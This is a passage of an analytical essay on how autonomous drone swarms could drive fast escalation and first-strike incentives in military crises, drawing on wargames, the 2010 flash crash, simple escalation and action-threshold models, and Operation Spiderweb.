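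Altmann and Sauer consider the result of such an encounter unpredictable, since neither side can test its swarm against the other's and no engineer can list every possible outcome. They cite the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 theory of normal accidents, which he developed after studying the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in a system whose parts interact in ways its designers did not foresee and are so tightly coupled that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. The second Patriot shootdown fits this description well. The pilot died because a false missile track, an automatic mode and an order to ready the launchers combined, and none of these would have killed him alone.

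Two opposing swarms would be a worse system than a power station in one respect, because nobody designed the combination. The theory does not predict how often accidents will happen or how large they will be. Other researchers who study organisations have pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people run complicated, tightly coupled operations with few accidents, largely because they practise constantly. Rival swarms could get some of that practice only if they patrolled near each other in quiet times.

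The scenario also requires two similar forces. Altmann and Sauer do not expect this kind of escalation against an opponent without autonomous weapons. Both governments must also have authorized their machines to attack in reply, because a swarm that is only allowed to watch and evade would not return fire.

### A simple model of the exchange

A small model helps to show when such an exchange would grow. It is an illustration with invented numbers. One side launches some drones by mistake, and from then on each side answers the other's last move with a fixed multiple of it:

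size of the nth reply = size of the first move × (multiple)ⁿ

If a reply comes every half second and each uses 1.2 times as many drones as the last, a mistake with one drone leads to a reply with about 38 drones after 10 seconds, or 20 replies (1.2 to the power of 20). If each reply uses 0.9 times as many drones as the last, the exchange dies away. A first move of ten drones leads to a reply of about one after 10 seconds, though by then the two sides have launched about 90 drones between them.

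The two sides may use different multiples. If one answers with 1.5 times the force it meets and the other with 0.6 times, the product is 0.9, so the exchange shrinks by a tenth with every full round. One side can therefore stop the growth alone. Against a rival that always answers with 1.2 times the force it meets, any multiple below about 0.83 makes the exchange shrink. But the side using that multiple must accept more fire than it returns, and few armed forces would want to commit to that in advance.

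No programmer would type in a multiple of 1.2. In practice it would come out of several settings and circumstances:

- **Weapons per target.** A force that sends two drones at every attacker starts with a multiple of about two.
- **Permitted targets.** Software that may shoot only at incoming weapons gives the other side less to answer than software that also attacks the launcher.
- **Counting errors.** If sensors count decoys or wreckage as new attackers, the reply grows although the attack did not.
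- **Shared alarms.** A network that passes the warning to neighbouring units brings more weapons into the reply.
- **Losses.** A destroyed drone cannot answer, so successful attacks push the multiple down. The prospect of losing drones may push it up, since software could be written to use them first.

The model's weakest assumption is the fixed multiple. Laird (2020), in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, warns that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat a drop in enemy fire as an opening and attack harder. An exchange that was shrinking at a multiple of 0.9 could then intensify again because one side had reduced its fire. The model also treats force as a single quantity that grows smoothly. In a real crisis, the thirtieth drone might hit an empty launcher and the thirty-first a barracks, which would matter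 far more to a cabinet.

### Flight time, ammunition and limits on fire

Half a second may be long enough for software to classify a launch and give an order, but weapons have to travel. A drone flying at 50 metres a second, the speed in the earlier example of a base under attack, needs 40 seconds to cover two kilometres. Whether that slows the exchange depends on what triggers each reply. With a multiple of 1.2 throughout, the time needed for 38-fold growth varies enormously:

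| What each side waits for before replying | Time between moves | Time for force to grow 38-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Software detects a launch | 0.5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| A drone arrives from 2 km away | 40 seconds | 13 minutes |
| A commander checks and approves | 10 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| A government deliberates | 1 day | 20 days |

Flight time therefore slows escalation only if the software waits for something to be hit before it responds. If it responds to launches, it can order many more before anything is hit. Suppose each side has 100 drones. At a multiple of 1.2, both sides have launched everything within 10 seconds, and all 200 drones are in the air half a minute before the first one reaches its target. Operators with a working radio link could use that half minute to call off the attack, but nobody could recall drones like the V2Us that Ukraine recovered in late 2025,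 which had no means of contact with an operator.

Ammunition limits the size of the exchange, but the exchange stops only when both sides have nothing left to launch. A limit written into the orders takes effect sooner. If neither side's software may launch more than ten drones without a person's approval, the same exchange ends after four and a half seconds, with 20 drones launched instead of 200. Twenty armed drones can still kill people, but both governments keep most of their forces and can discuss the incident.

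Some analysts place swarms among the slower weapons. In a 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, Junichi Fukuda sorted autonomous systems using a scheme from RAND, an American research organisation. He classed cyber defence, missile defence and the systems that protect tanks from rockets as working at machine speed. He put large swarms and loitering weapons, which circle while they search for a target, in a slower group where people can remain in the loop, and therefore rated their risk of escalation as probably lower. This reasoning applies better to a swarm that takes an hour to cross a strait than to two swarms a few hundred metres apart.

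Software can also remove some of the delay by choosing which unit fires. The nuclear policy scholar Stephen Herzog gives an example in Keating (2026), *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. The United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed missile from very far away, but the launch fails. An AI battle management system then gives the job to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. The switch is efficient for the attacker, but it could cut the time China has to judge whether the attack is nuclear from minutes to seconds. Swarms reassign tasks in much the same way, and choosing the nearest available drone also gives the other side the least warning.

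Jamming and cyber attacks have almost no travel time, and guns at close range have very little. A runaway exchange within seconds is therefore most plausible between forces that are very near each other or are attacking each other's networks. For drones launched from farther away, the physical exchange takes minutes, unless both sides have set their software to launch in response to the other's launches.

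### The flash crash and the $23.7 million textbook

Nobody has observed two armed swarms escalating each other, so Altmann and Sauer use examples from commerce, where algorithms that react to one another have already run out of control.

In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon's marketplace reached $23.7 million. Two sellers were using software that set each one's price from the other's. The biologist Michael Eisen tracked the prices and worked out the rules. One program set its price at about 0.998 times the other's, and the second set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Multiplying the two factors gives roughly 1.27, so the price rose by more than a quarter each time both had adjusted, even though one seller was always trying to undercut the other. The rise took weeks because the programs changed their prices about once a day, and it ended when one of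 the sellers intervened, before anyone had bought the book.

The second case, the flash crash of 6 May 2010, was much faster. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 9% of its value within minutes and recovered in less than an hour, according to Keating. Altmann and Sauer write that high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, played an essential part. Circuit breakers, which automatically suspend trading when prices move too fast, then stopped the fall from setting off further falls. On the Chicago futures exchange, a pause of only five seconds was enough for prices to begin to recover.

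These cases show that rules which look sensible separately can produce an absurd result together, even when no program malfunctions. The textbook case also shows that two slow programs can do this if nobody is watching. Neither case shows how likely the same thing is between armed forces, which differ from these examples in ways that could make it more or less likely.

The most important difference is that an exchange can halt trading for everyone at the same moment. As Altmann and Sauer point out, that works because an authority above the traders enforces shared rules. States have no such authority above them. A government that switches off its swarm while the other side's is still attacking may lose the swarm, whereas the textbook seller could stop alone at no cost.

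Losses in war, such as a sunken ship, are also harder to undo than the fall in share prices, which was reversed within the hour. Altmann and Sauer note that small crashes and interventions occur daily in markets, so exchanges and regulators can study what went wrong and adjust their rules, though people still disagree about whether the rules would prevent another large crash. Armed forces have very few encounters between rival automated weapons to learn from.

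Other differences make automated escalation easier to limit in combat than in trading. A swarm runs out of drones, while a trading program can keep selling shares without having to build anything. A drone may also need a minute to arrive, whereas an order to sell takes effect almost at once. Finally, armies can keep their automated forces apart, but a stock exchange can't separate its traders because its purpose is to bring them together.

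The analogy with financial markets remains popular. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses it to argue that weapons that passed their own tests could still produce a catastrophe when deployed against each other. The inference from the financial cases is reasonable, but it adds no military evidence.

### The argument for a flash war

The best-known version of the argument comes from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he argues that each side hands more decisions to machines so that it can react faster than its enemy. Chinese military academics have speculated about a "battlefield singularity", in which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. An accident could then spiral into a conflict. Scharre warns that war could have its own version of a flash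 crash, a flash war, because a battlefield has no equivalent of the financial regulators who can halt trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly.

The argument holds even if commanders are not reckless. According to a summary of a later interview with him by Rodriguez, Scharre thinks that armed forces don't necessarily want to take people out of the loop, but that competition drives them towards it. Bob Work expressed the same worry from inside the Pentagon when he remarked on rivals who trust their machines more.

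*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) accepts that autonomous systems would have an edge over human-controlled ones because they react faster, and that this could remove the time for careful thought that helps states back away from nuclear war. It also suggests that such systems could buy time and make military communications harder to disrupt. A government that can still reach its forces after the first minutes of fighting has a better chance of ordering them to stop.

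A state crosses the threshold between peace and war only when it answers an event, such as a fast battle, with sustained force. In the model, two swarms of a hundred drones are used up in 10 seconds. People must then decide whether to send more, unless the two governments have also automated the sending of reinforcements. Machines can create the event very quickly, but they could supply the sustained force only if a government had delegated far more to them than the defence of a ship or a patrol.

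The more plausible danger is that the machines will have already fought a battle by the time governments respond, leaving them little room to contain it. Laird argues that if action moves faster than political decisions, leaders lose control over escalation because they don't have the time they need to exchange signals and look for a diplomatic way out. He borrows the political scientist Alexander George's idea of a constant tension between what commanders need to fight well and what leaders need to keep control of events. He adds that acting faster than an opponent can decide is a different matter when the opponent has nuclear weapons.

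AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly argues that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to a machine, but it lists machine speed, arms racing and miscalculation among the ways AI may already make people more likely to choose war. On this reading, the term "flash war" fits the opening exchange but is misleading about what follows.

### RAND's wargame

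The most direct attempt to play out such a crisis is a wargame RAND ran for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. In an interview for RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong described the setting as a future in which China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all of them have AI and autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could lead to escalation at the same speed.

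Fukuda's article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation follows the game move by move:

1. China declares that it will impose its will on the region. The United States answers with a cyber attack that cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI system for supporting decisions. The carrier is not very modern, so the loss has little effect.
2. Japan and the United States hold a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, with the missile defences of their warships set to work fully autonomously. China only watches.
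3. China's AI sends a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans see no point in the move and are bewildered by it. The blockade fails.
4. China turns to unrestricted submarine warfare and uses AI and drones launched from ships to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sinks.
5. Japan and the United States send forces to hunt the submarines. China shoots down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies decide that this is unacceptable and sink a Chinese submarine with a crew on board, which causes the first deaths of the game.
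6. China fires missiles at the allied fleets in a full-scale attack. Missile defences stop some of them, but the fleets suffer damage and casualties and withdraw out of range. China declares victory.

The game ended there. The American side said that it would otherwise have considered attacking China's carriers.

According to RAND's summary of the report, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Wong said the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. But neither the summary nor Wong identifies the move in which speed had this effect, and it is hard to find in Fukuda's account. Automated forces respond to each other within seconds in Altmann and Sauer's scenario, but not in Fukuda's account. Japan and the United States sank the submarine after deciding that China had gone too far, and China retaliated with a missile attack.

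Fukuda himself attributes the escalation to other causes. The Americans could not work out what the AI-directed blockade was for, and uncrewed ships and aircraft seemed safe to attack because nobody would die. China may have considered the loss of some uncrewed aircraft minor, but its opponents did not. This is ordinary inadvertent escalation, which could have developed over days. Wong recalled that her team had wondered beforehand whether robots might simply destroy each other without anybody caring, but she said it was "a different game" once people had died.

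RAND drew a more general lesson from how the two sides used people and machines. China left many decisions to machines but still had crews in its submarines and ships. Japan and the United States kept people in charge of decisions and put more machines in the places where fighting might start. According to Fukuda, RAND considers the Chinese arrangement more dangerous because the machines act before people can step in and any mistake is likely to cost lives. The allied arrangement lowers both risks, but it left Japan and the United States reacting to China, which largely determined when the crisis escalated. A government might conclude from this result that restraint is safer, or that it leads to defeat.

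RAND reports that the players also changed the autonomous settings of their systems during the conflict to signal resolve and commitment. A fleet whose missile defences fire without human approval is harder to intimidate, because its government has given up the chance to hesitate. Keating describes a 2019 paper in which Michael Horowitz imagined the Cuban Missile Crisis along these lines. President Kennedy could have told Moscow that automated ships would fire on any vessel that tried to run the blockade. If the Soviet leaders had believed him, the threat might have worked better than one that depended on Kennedy's willingness to order an attack, but the machines would have had to interpret every ambiguous incident correctly.

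In the RAND game the allies' autonomous setting did not provoke China, and Fukuda mentions no sign that it deterred China either. Altmann and Sauer observe that an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one can look the same from the outside, so in a real crisis a rival has to trust a government's claim that its weapons are autonomous. A government that puts its defences on automatic to show resolve also leaves itself less time to correct a mistake when tension is highest.

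One game cannot show how often any of this would happen. Other players might have ignored the blockade or spared the submarine, and RAND calls the report exploratory. A game with human players is also poorly suited to studying machine speed, because people discuss each move for minutes or hours. They can experience the confusion that automated weapons cause, but not an exchange that ends in 10 seconds. The game is therefore better evidence of how people react to a rival's machines than of how the machines would react to each other.

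Later exercises have had more participants, but they do not fill this gap. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports crisis games from early 2023, designed as a randomised trial, for players with at least ten years' experience in national security. The games tested how players' knowledge of a rival great power's use of AI affected their decisions in a crisis, so they again studied human judgement. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared the choices of 107 national security experts with those of language models, not the reactions of weapons software.

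A game at Stanford's Hoover Institution came closer to the case of a false shot. Keating played one of the senior Chinese commanders deciding whether to switch on an AI system that coordinated the defences of all their ships. It had been 95% accurate in tests. His group turned it on but required a final human order before it could fire, and every other group did the same, however dangerous the crisis became. In the script, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed American troops. Because the designers had written the malfunction in advance, the game is not evidence of how likely one is. The steps that followed were political. American politicians and media demanded payback, US ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and the president moved towards a formal alliance with the island.

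## Why swarms can make striking first more attractive

In the RAND and Hoover games, machines did some of the early fighting, and people then decided how far to take the conflict. A government can also choose war before any fighting starts because it fears losing too much if the other side strikes first. Swarms could strengthen that fear even if every machine worked perfectly.

### Reciprocal fear and the action threshold

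The American economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in the late 1950s, when strategists were worried about surprise nuclear attack. He illustrated it with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both may want only for the burglar to leave. But each may suspect that the other is about to shoot, and can guess that the other suspects the same of him, so both have a reason to shoot first. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

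The fear is dangerous only if shooting first brings an advantage. If both men stood behind thick walls, neither would gain by firing first, so both could wait. Two states in that position would have crisis stability, meaning that neither would feel pressure to strike first.

A simple calculation shows what that pressure depends on. Count a crisis that ends peacefully as costing nothing. Striking first costs c whatever the other side intended, because the attacker has to bear the retaliation and the other consequences of starting a war. Waiting costs nothing if no attack comes and d if one does. If the probability of an enemy attack is p, the expected cost of waiting is p × d, so striking first looks better when

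p × d > c, or p > c ÷ d

The ratio c ÷ d is the action threshold. With invented numbers, it moves like this:

| Situation | c | d | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Striking first becomes half as costly | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| The government disperses its forces, so it would lose less by waiting | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Both changes together | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |

At the starting point, a government that wanted only to limit its losses would attack once it thought an enemy attack was more than 20% likely. By its own estimate, there could then be almost an 80% chance that it was starting a war the enemy had not planned. If c is at least as large as d, striking first is never better than waiting, even when an enemy attack is certain.

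In a crisis, reciprocal fear can quickly raise leaders' estimates of p. Suppose each government sees a 10% chance that the other has already decided on war. With a threshold of 20%, both wait. Each then considers that a rival with no such plan might still attack out of fear, and puts the chance of that at 15%. The total probability is now 10% plus 15% of the remaining 90%, or 23.5%, which is over the threshold, although neither has learned anything new about the other's plans. With a threshold of 50%, neither would strike unless it put the chance of an attack from fear alone above about 44%.

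The formula makes a first strike look better than it is, because it assumes that a needless war harms the attacker no more than one that was coming anyway. If striking brings a loss of 20 when the enemy was about to attack but 60 when it was not, the starting threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.43. The formula also leaves out ministers' other options, such as moving their forces, putting them on alert or telephoning the rival. No government can measure c and d precisely, but their ratio helps identify which features of a weapon make a crisis more dangerous.

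### How swarms change the two costs

Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to strengthen the incentives for a premeditated attack for three reasons: they put no crews at risk, they can be cheap, and swarms are hard to defend against. The first two reduce what the attacker stands to lose. The third can also reduce the attacker's losses and increase those of the side that waits.

A government that puts no crews at risk faces less political danger at home, particularly in a democracy. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned that drones "make it easier for States to deploy deadly and targeted force" on other countries' territory. But he was talking about the drones of the time, which states had used mostly against opponents with little ability to hit back. In a raid on such an opponent, the danger to pilots may be a large part of c. Against a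 rival with missiles and an air force, most of c is retaliation against the attacker's cities and bases, which comes whether or not the first wave carried pilots.

Low cost has a similarly limited effect. Small drones like the American Perdix can be disposable, and manufacturers may eventually print them in large batches. But the drones cost very little compared with a war, and Altmann and Sauer concede that a cheap weapon is not necessarily more likely to be used. Low cost matters mainly because it lets a government buy thousands of drones, use many of them in an opening attack, and still have enough for the following weeks.

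Those numbers matter most when they overwhelm the defences. A swarm can attack from many directions at once, and larger aircraft can carry short-range drones close to the target. The smallest drones carry at most a few hundred grams of explosive, enough to damage a radar antenna or kill a political leader but not to wreck a runway. If such a strike also cripples the enemy's ability to retaliate, c falls sharply. If retaliation accounts for 15 of the 20 units of c in the example, a swarm that prevented two-thirds of it would halve c to 10 and lower the threshold to 0.1.

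Altmann and Sauer think that none of the three factors would add anything radically new to military decisions by itself, and that the incentive to attack first comes from their combination. The calculation supports a narrower version of this claim, in which saturation creates most of the incentive against a strong rival. The other two factors matter mainly because they make a large swarm affordable and politically easier to send.

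Chinese specialists see swarms as both an opportunity and a threat. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), published by the American research organisation CNA, reports that they list lower casualties and lower production costs among the advantages of uncrewed systems. They also say that drone operators are easier to train and that swarms help weaker armed forces against stronger ones. But they warn that foreign swarms threaten China's navy, and they want countermeasures. Reciprocal fear requires a state to believe both that it would gain from using swarms and that it would suffer from the enemy's.

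A swarm is also vulnerable before it takes off. A hundred drones may fit on two lorries or one ship, where a single missile could destroy them all. Their owner might launch them early because it expects to lose them otherwise, even if it doubts that the attack will achieve much. Strategists call this use-or-lose pressure, and it raises d, the loss from waiting. James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, warned in a 2020 article on drone swarming that AI-enabled swarms would combine range, accuracy, mass and speed, and so make use-or-lose situations more likely. The warning applies most to a force that keeps its drones together and within an enemy's reach.

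A side that strikes first can also gain an advantage in numbers. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) describes a March 2026 article in PLA Daily, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, that proposed large-scale swarm operations as a way to win through quantity. The article invoked Lanchester's square law, a First World War formula in which a force's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers. In theory, two equal forces of 100 drones would destroy each other completely. If one side first destroyed 30 of the other's drones on the ground, the strengths would be 10,000 (100²) and 4,900 (70²). The attacker would then win with about 71 drones left, the square root of the difference.

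The Chinese writers used the law to argue for large numbers, and it only implies an advantage in striking first. That advantage is also weaker in practice than in the formula, which assumes that every drone can attack any enemy drone. This assumption might hold for two swarms over the same stretch of sea, but not for drones scattered across a country.

### Helping the offensive and rewarding the first strike

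Cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather forces for an attack. *The Art of Swarming*, a CSIS report (Jensen, 2026), argues that drone swarms can make attacks viable again if commanders have a clear operational concept for using them. It explores how US forces could use swarms in Kaliningrad, the Baltics and the South China Sea. *Achtung Swarm*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, similarly proposes "swarm maneuver groups" to break up the networks of sensors and missiles that keep an enemy's ships and aircraft at a distance.

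If Jensen is right, attacking becomes easier, but not necessarily more urgent. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) follow earlier scholars in separating the ease of attack from the advantage of moving first. A weapon might help attackers so much that a country could retake lost territory within days, which would give its government little reason to hurry. By contrast, two missile batteries on open ground might each be able to destroy the other but unable to capture anything, and whichever fired first would gain a great deal.

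Swarms that restore the offensive would therefore lower the threshold for action most if their first attack destroyed something the enemy needed to strike back. Kaliningrad is a worrying example because it is Russian territory between two NATO members, Poland and Lithuania. If Russian commanders there expected a war to begin with a swarm attack on their air defences, waiting would seem more dangerous to them, whatever Washington intended. Jensen's proposal is about how to fight a war, but the forces it requires would also be present during a crisis, before any war began.

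Scholars disagree about whether an advantage for attackers makes war more likely. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that when attack is easy, states feel more threatened by one another and more inclined to attack as a precaution. They also cite James Fearon's counterargument that easy conquest makes a war's outcome more uncertain, which may deter cautious leaders from starting one.

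*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter, smaller and less damaging. The states do worst in between, where they must arm heavily to deter each other. This is a reason not to judge a weapon by the risk of war alone, but in a crisis the immediate concern is whether war begins.

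Other analysts think that the new weapons favour defenders. Hammes and Montgomery (2024), in *Joint Warfighting Concept 2034*, expect better sensors, better command systems and mass-produced precision weapons to bring a period of defensive dominance on land, at sea and in the air, but they still want US forces to practise timely offensive manoeuvre. If holding a position gives an advantage, the side that occupies it first may benefit, so even defensive weapons can encourage a race to get there. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, in *Will the Drone Always Get Through? Offensive Myths and Defensive Realities*, object that most writers have assumed, without testing it, that new technologies favour attackers.

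A mistaken belief that attackers have the advantage can be enough to cause a war. Garfinkel and Dafoe recall that European powers before 1914 failed to foresee years of attrition, often explained by historians as a failure to see how much machine guns and barbed wire had strengthened the defence. The action threshold depends on what leaders think c and d are. A minister who has read that swarms always get through may act on that belief, even if the enemy's air defences would have stopped most of them.

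### How the advantage can pass to the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe studied how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides' forces grow in proportion. In their models of ground invasions and of the search for software flaws, growth first helps the attacker and later the defender, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. War on the Rocks, an American defence website, explains that when both sides search harder for software flaws, the attacker at first finds more that the defender has missed, but eventually the defender finds them all and leaves nothing to exploit.

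A hypothetical drone attack illustrates their invasion model. Ten routes lead to a base, and each side can send at most 50 drones down a route at once without crowding. Each defending drone stops one attacker. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it covers all ten routes equally, while the attacker fills as few routes as possible.

| Drones on each side | Defenders on each route | Routes attacked | Attackers that get through |
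|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 1 | 45 |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 80 |
| 250 | 25 | 5 | 125 |
| 400 | 40 | 8 | 80 |
| 500 | 50 | 10 | 0 |

As both sides add drones, the share of attackers that get through falls. But the damage depends on the number that get through, which rises until each side has 250 drones. Beyond that, the defender's drones fill more and more of the routes the attacker has to use, until at 500 per side they leave no gap.

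The result depends on the limit of 50 drones per route. If the attacker could send all 500 down one route, 450 would get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect no such turning point in missile defence. They use a standard formula:

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D ÷ A)

Here A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor hits its missile and Q the chance that a missile that gets through hits the ship. With one interceptor for each missile, a P of 0.8 and a Q of 1, an attack of ten missiles scores two hits on average, and an attack of 100 scores 20. Larger numbers keep favouring the attacker because the ship cannot surround itself with a wall of interceptors, which would interfere with one another and endanger friendly forces.

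Drones might come closer to forming that wall, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it "plausible but far from certain" that growing swarms will eventually favour the defender. In the nearer term, they expect larger swarms to help attackers.

Even a perfect wall of defensive drones protects a base only if it is in the air when the attack comes. If each drone flies for 30 minutes and then needs 90 minutes to land and recharge, the base in the example needs 2,000 drones to keep 500 on patrol. An attacker who chooses when to strike needs only 500. A defence that depends on warning can therefore be strong in a war and still tempt an enemy to strike by surprise.

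*Swords and Shields*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, points out that armed forces are developing swarms to overwhelm air defences, but that autonomy can also improve those defences and the threat of swarms is already driving such improvements. Supply is another obstacle for defenders, however. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that drone defences were in high demand and short supply. In June 2025 the United States sent its own forces in the Middle East a shipment of anti-drone rockets intended for Ukraine. CNAS also expected attackers to launch larger salvos. On that evidence, defenders were still on the part of the curve where larger numbers hurt them.

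### Forces that are hard to destroy in one blow

Swarms can also make a first strike less attractive, because cheap drones can be spread out so that no single target is worth destroying. An attacker facing 100 aircraft at four bases has only four sites to hit. If the defender instead kept 2,000 drones spread evenly across 400 sheds, the attacker would have to find 320 sheds and hit them at nearly the same time to destroy 80% of the drones, and 400 drones would survive to retaliate.

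Dispersal lowers the owner's d, because the owner has less to lose by waiting, and raises the rival's c, because the rival would suffer more retaliation if it struck first. If both sides disperse enough to bring c up to 40 and d down to 40, the threshold is 1, and neither gains by striking first, however frightened it becomes. Nuclear powers applied the same idea earlier when they put missiles on submarines, where an enemy could not destroy them all at once.

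Cogan and Panda argue in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* that drones can strengthen Taiwan's defence by raising an invader's losses, complicating its supplies and making the outcome harder to predict. They say this depends on affordable procurement, factories that can keep producing in wartime, suitable doctrine and an answer to Chinese countermeasures. Even a large number of drones would need to be dispersed rather than stored in one warehouse beside a port.

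*Dispersion Will Not Save You* (Lynch and Molani, 2026) argues that dispersal is not enough. Its opening example is the M14, a highway that Russian forces have long used to reach Crimea. Trucks there travelled beyond the range of the drones that threatened movement closer to the fighting. Longer-range "middle-strike" drones remove that kind of safety. If an attacker can watch a large area continuously and has a cheap drone for every truck, dispersal might reduce d from 100 only to 80, rather than to 40, which would give a threshold of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

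Scattered forces are also harder to command. A crew in a remote shed may lose contact with headquarters and never launch its drones, and that possibility weakens the deterrent. The government can reduce this risk by giving crews the authority to launch in advance, but doing so makes an unauthorised launch more likely. Dispersal therefore helps most when the government has arranged it in peacetime, with reliable communications and strict orders.

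### Conventional swarms and nuclear forces

For a nuclear-armed state, the largest possible value of d is the loss of its ability to retaliate. *Swords and Shields* explains that many scholars regard nuclear weapons as the ultimate defensive weapon, because a state that can always retaliate is extremely dangerous to attack. By this reasoning, any technology that weakens a state's ability to retaliate favours the offensive, even if it carries no nuclear warhead.

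Altmann and Sauer list targets that a swarm could attack with little explosive: missile launchers and bombers, command systems, antennas, sensors and air intakes. They doubt that an attacker would be very confident of disarming a nuclear power this way, but they expect the possibility alone to increase nervousness and distrust. Russia was reportedly alarmed when Americans suggested using stealthy drones for missile defence. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that the problem is older than drones, since precise conventional weapons had already begun to threaten nuclear forces in the 1990s.

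Missiles carried on lorries would be very difficult to destroy in a disarming strike. Horowitz explains that drones could watch the launchers continuously while software combined data from many sensors, so an attacker might follow them almost in real time. The attacker would still have to track every launcher across a large country, pass on their positions and hit them all before they moved. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour would take 20 minutes to arrive from 60 kilometres away, by which time a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 13 kilometres away from its original position. A swarm that both tracked and attacked could avoid that delay, but it would first have to reach the launchers and survive.

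The attacker also needs to destroy every launcher. Suppose a state has 20 launchers, a swarm has a 90% chance of destroying each, and the attacks succeed or fail independently. The chance of destroying all 20 is then only about 12%. Even at 99% for each launcher, there is about an 18% chance that at least one survives. Horowitz is even more sceptical about finding missile submarines, because underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly, and very many would be needed.

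A 12% chance of destroying every land-based missile is far too low to make an attack sensible, but high enough to frighten the government that owns the missiles. Swarms could therefore give that government a reason to fire early while barely changing its rival's reasons for striking first. The danger is greater if the same radars and command posts serve both nuclear and conventional forces, as Horowitz notes they sometimes do, because an attack meant only to win a conventional battle could then put the nuclear forces at risk.

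### The attack on Russia's bomber bases and its aftermath

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025 is the closest real case. It showed that small conventional drones can damage part of a nuclear force, although it was not a swarm attack. Forecast International, a defence market research firm, reported that the drones struck dozens of parked strategic bombers. American officials later estimated a lower total of about 20 aircraft hit, about ten of them destroyed. A photograph published by RUSI shows Tu-95 and Tu-22 bombers under attack, along with A-50 radar aircraft, which give early warning of air attacks.

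The attack might have seemed to meet one of Russia's own conditions for using nuclear weapons. Its published doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows for nuclear use after an enemy attack on sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. Russia did not use nuclear weapons. Russian and Ukrainian delegations met in Istanbul the next day, as planned, and agreed to exchange prisoners. On 6 June Russia fired hundreds of drones and dozens of missiles at Kyiv and other cities and called the raid a response to Ukrainian attacks. It had carried out large raids before, so it is hard to say how much of this one was retaliation.

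The Russian response is evidence against the idea that any strike on nuclear-capable forces leads quickly to nuclear war, but it is weaker evidence about a crisis in peacetime. Russia and Ukraine had already been at war for more than three years. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons with which to follow up the attack, and Russia could still retaliate with its land-based missiles and submarines after losing some bombers, so it had no reason to use its remaining nuclear weapons for fear of losing them.

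The method used in Spiderweb may cause more lasting trouble than the damage it did. A government could not improvise such an elaborate operation after a crisis had begun, so it would have to smuggle the drones into its rival's country in peacetime and leave them there. Once governments know that this is possible, none can be sure that it has not already happened, and in a crisis every unexplained lorry near an airfield would make waiting seem more dangerous. But because they know about the threat in advance, governments also have time to build shelters, move aircraft between bases and search vehicles, all of which reduce d without threatening anyone.

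### Confidence in surviving a first strike

Some nuclear powers, unlike Russia, cannot count on being able to retaliate. Horowitz expects these states to take greater risks with automation, and he names North Korea and even Pakistan as possible examples. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons fits this pattern less well, and he relates it to Russia's belief that its conventional forces are weaker than those of the United States.

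His argument is about the risks states take with AI, but it also applies to the action threshold. Two governments might face the same enemy swarm and the same chance of being attacked, and both might have a c of 20. If one has submarines that the swarm cannot reach, its d might be 40, so it can wait until an attack is 50% likely. If the other has a dozen launchers on a few known roads, its d might be 100, so it reaches its threshold at 20%.

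Uncrewed systems could help the second government as well as threaten it. Horowitz points out that uncrewed aircraft or submarines that stayed out for months might make a small nuclear force harder to destroy. But he doubts that most states would want to put nuclear weapons on them, because that could weaken their control of the weapons.

Horowitz expects armed forces to overestimate new technology most in its early years, and he warns that a state which believes AI has given it superior surveillance may take more risks in a crisis. Such a state would set c too low because it would expect to find and destroy weapons that in fact survive to retaliate. An attacker's overconfidence in its swarm may therefore be most dangerous when the defender has too little trust in its own deterrent.

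## How a crisis lowers the evidence needed to act

A government that knew its action threshold exactly would still have to estimate how likely an attack was. That estimate depends both on what its sensors show and on how likely it already thought an attack was. In a crisis, leaders already half expect an attack, so a radar contact that a crew would dismiss in a quiet year may be enough to make them act.

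### The same alarm in peacetime and in a crisis

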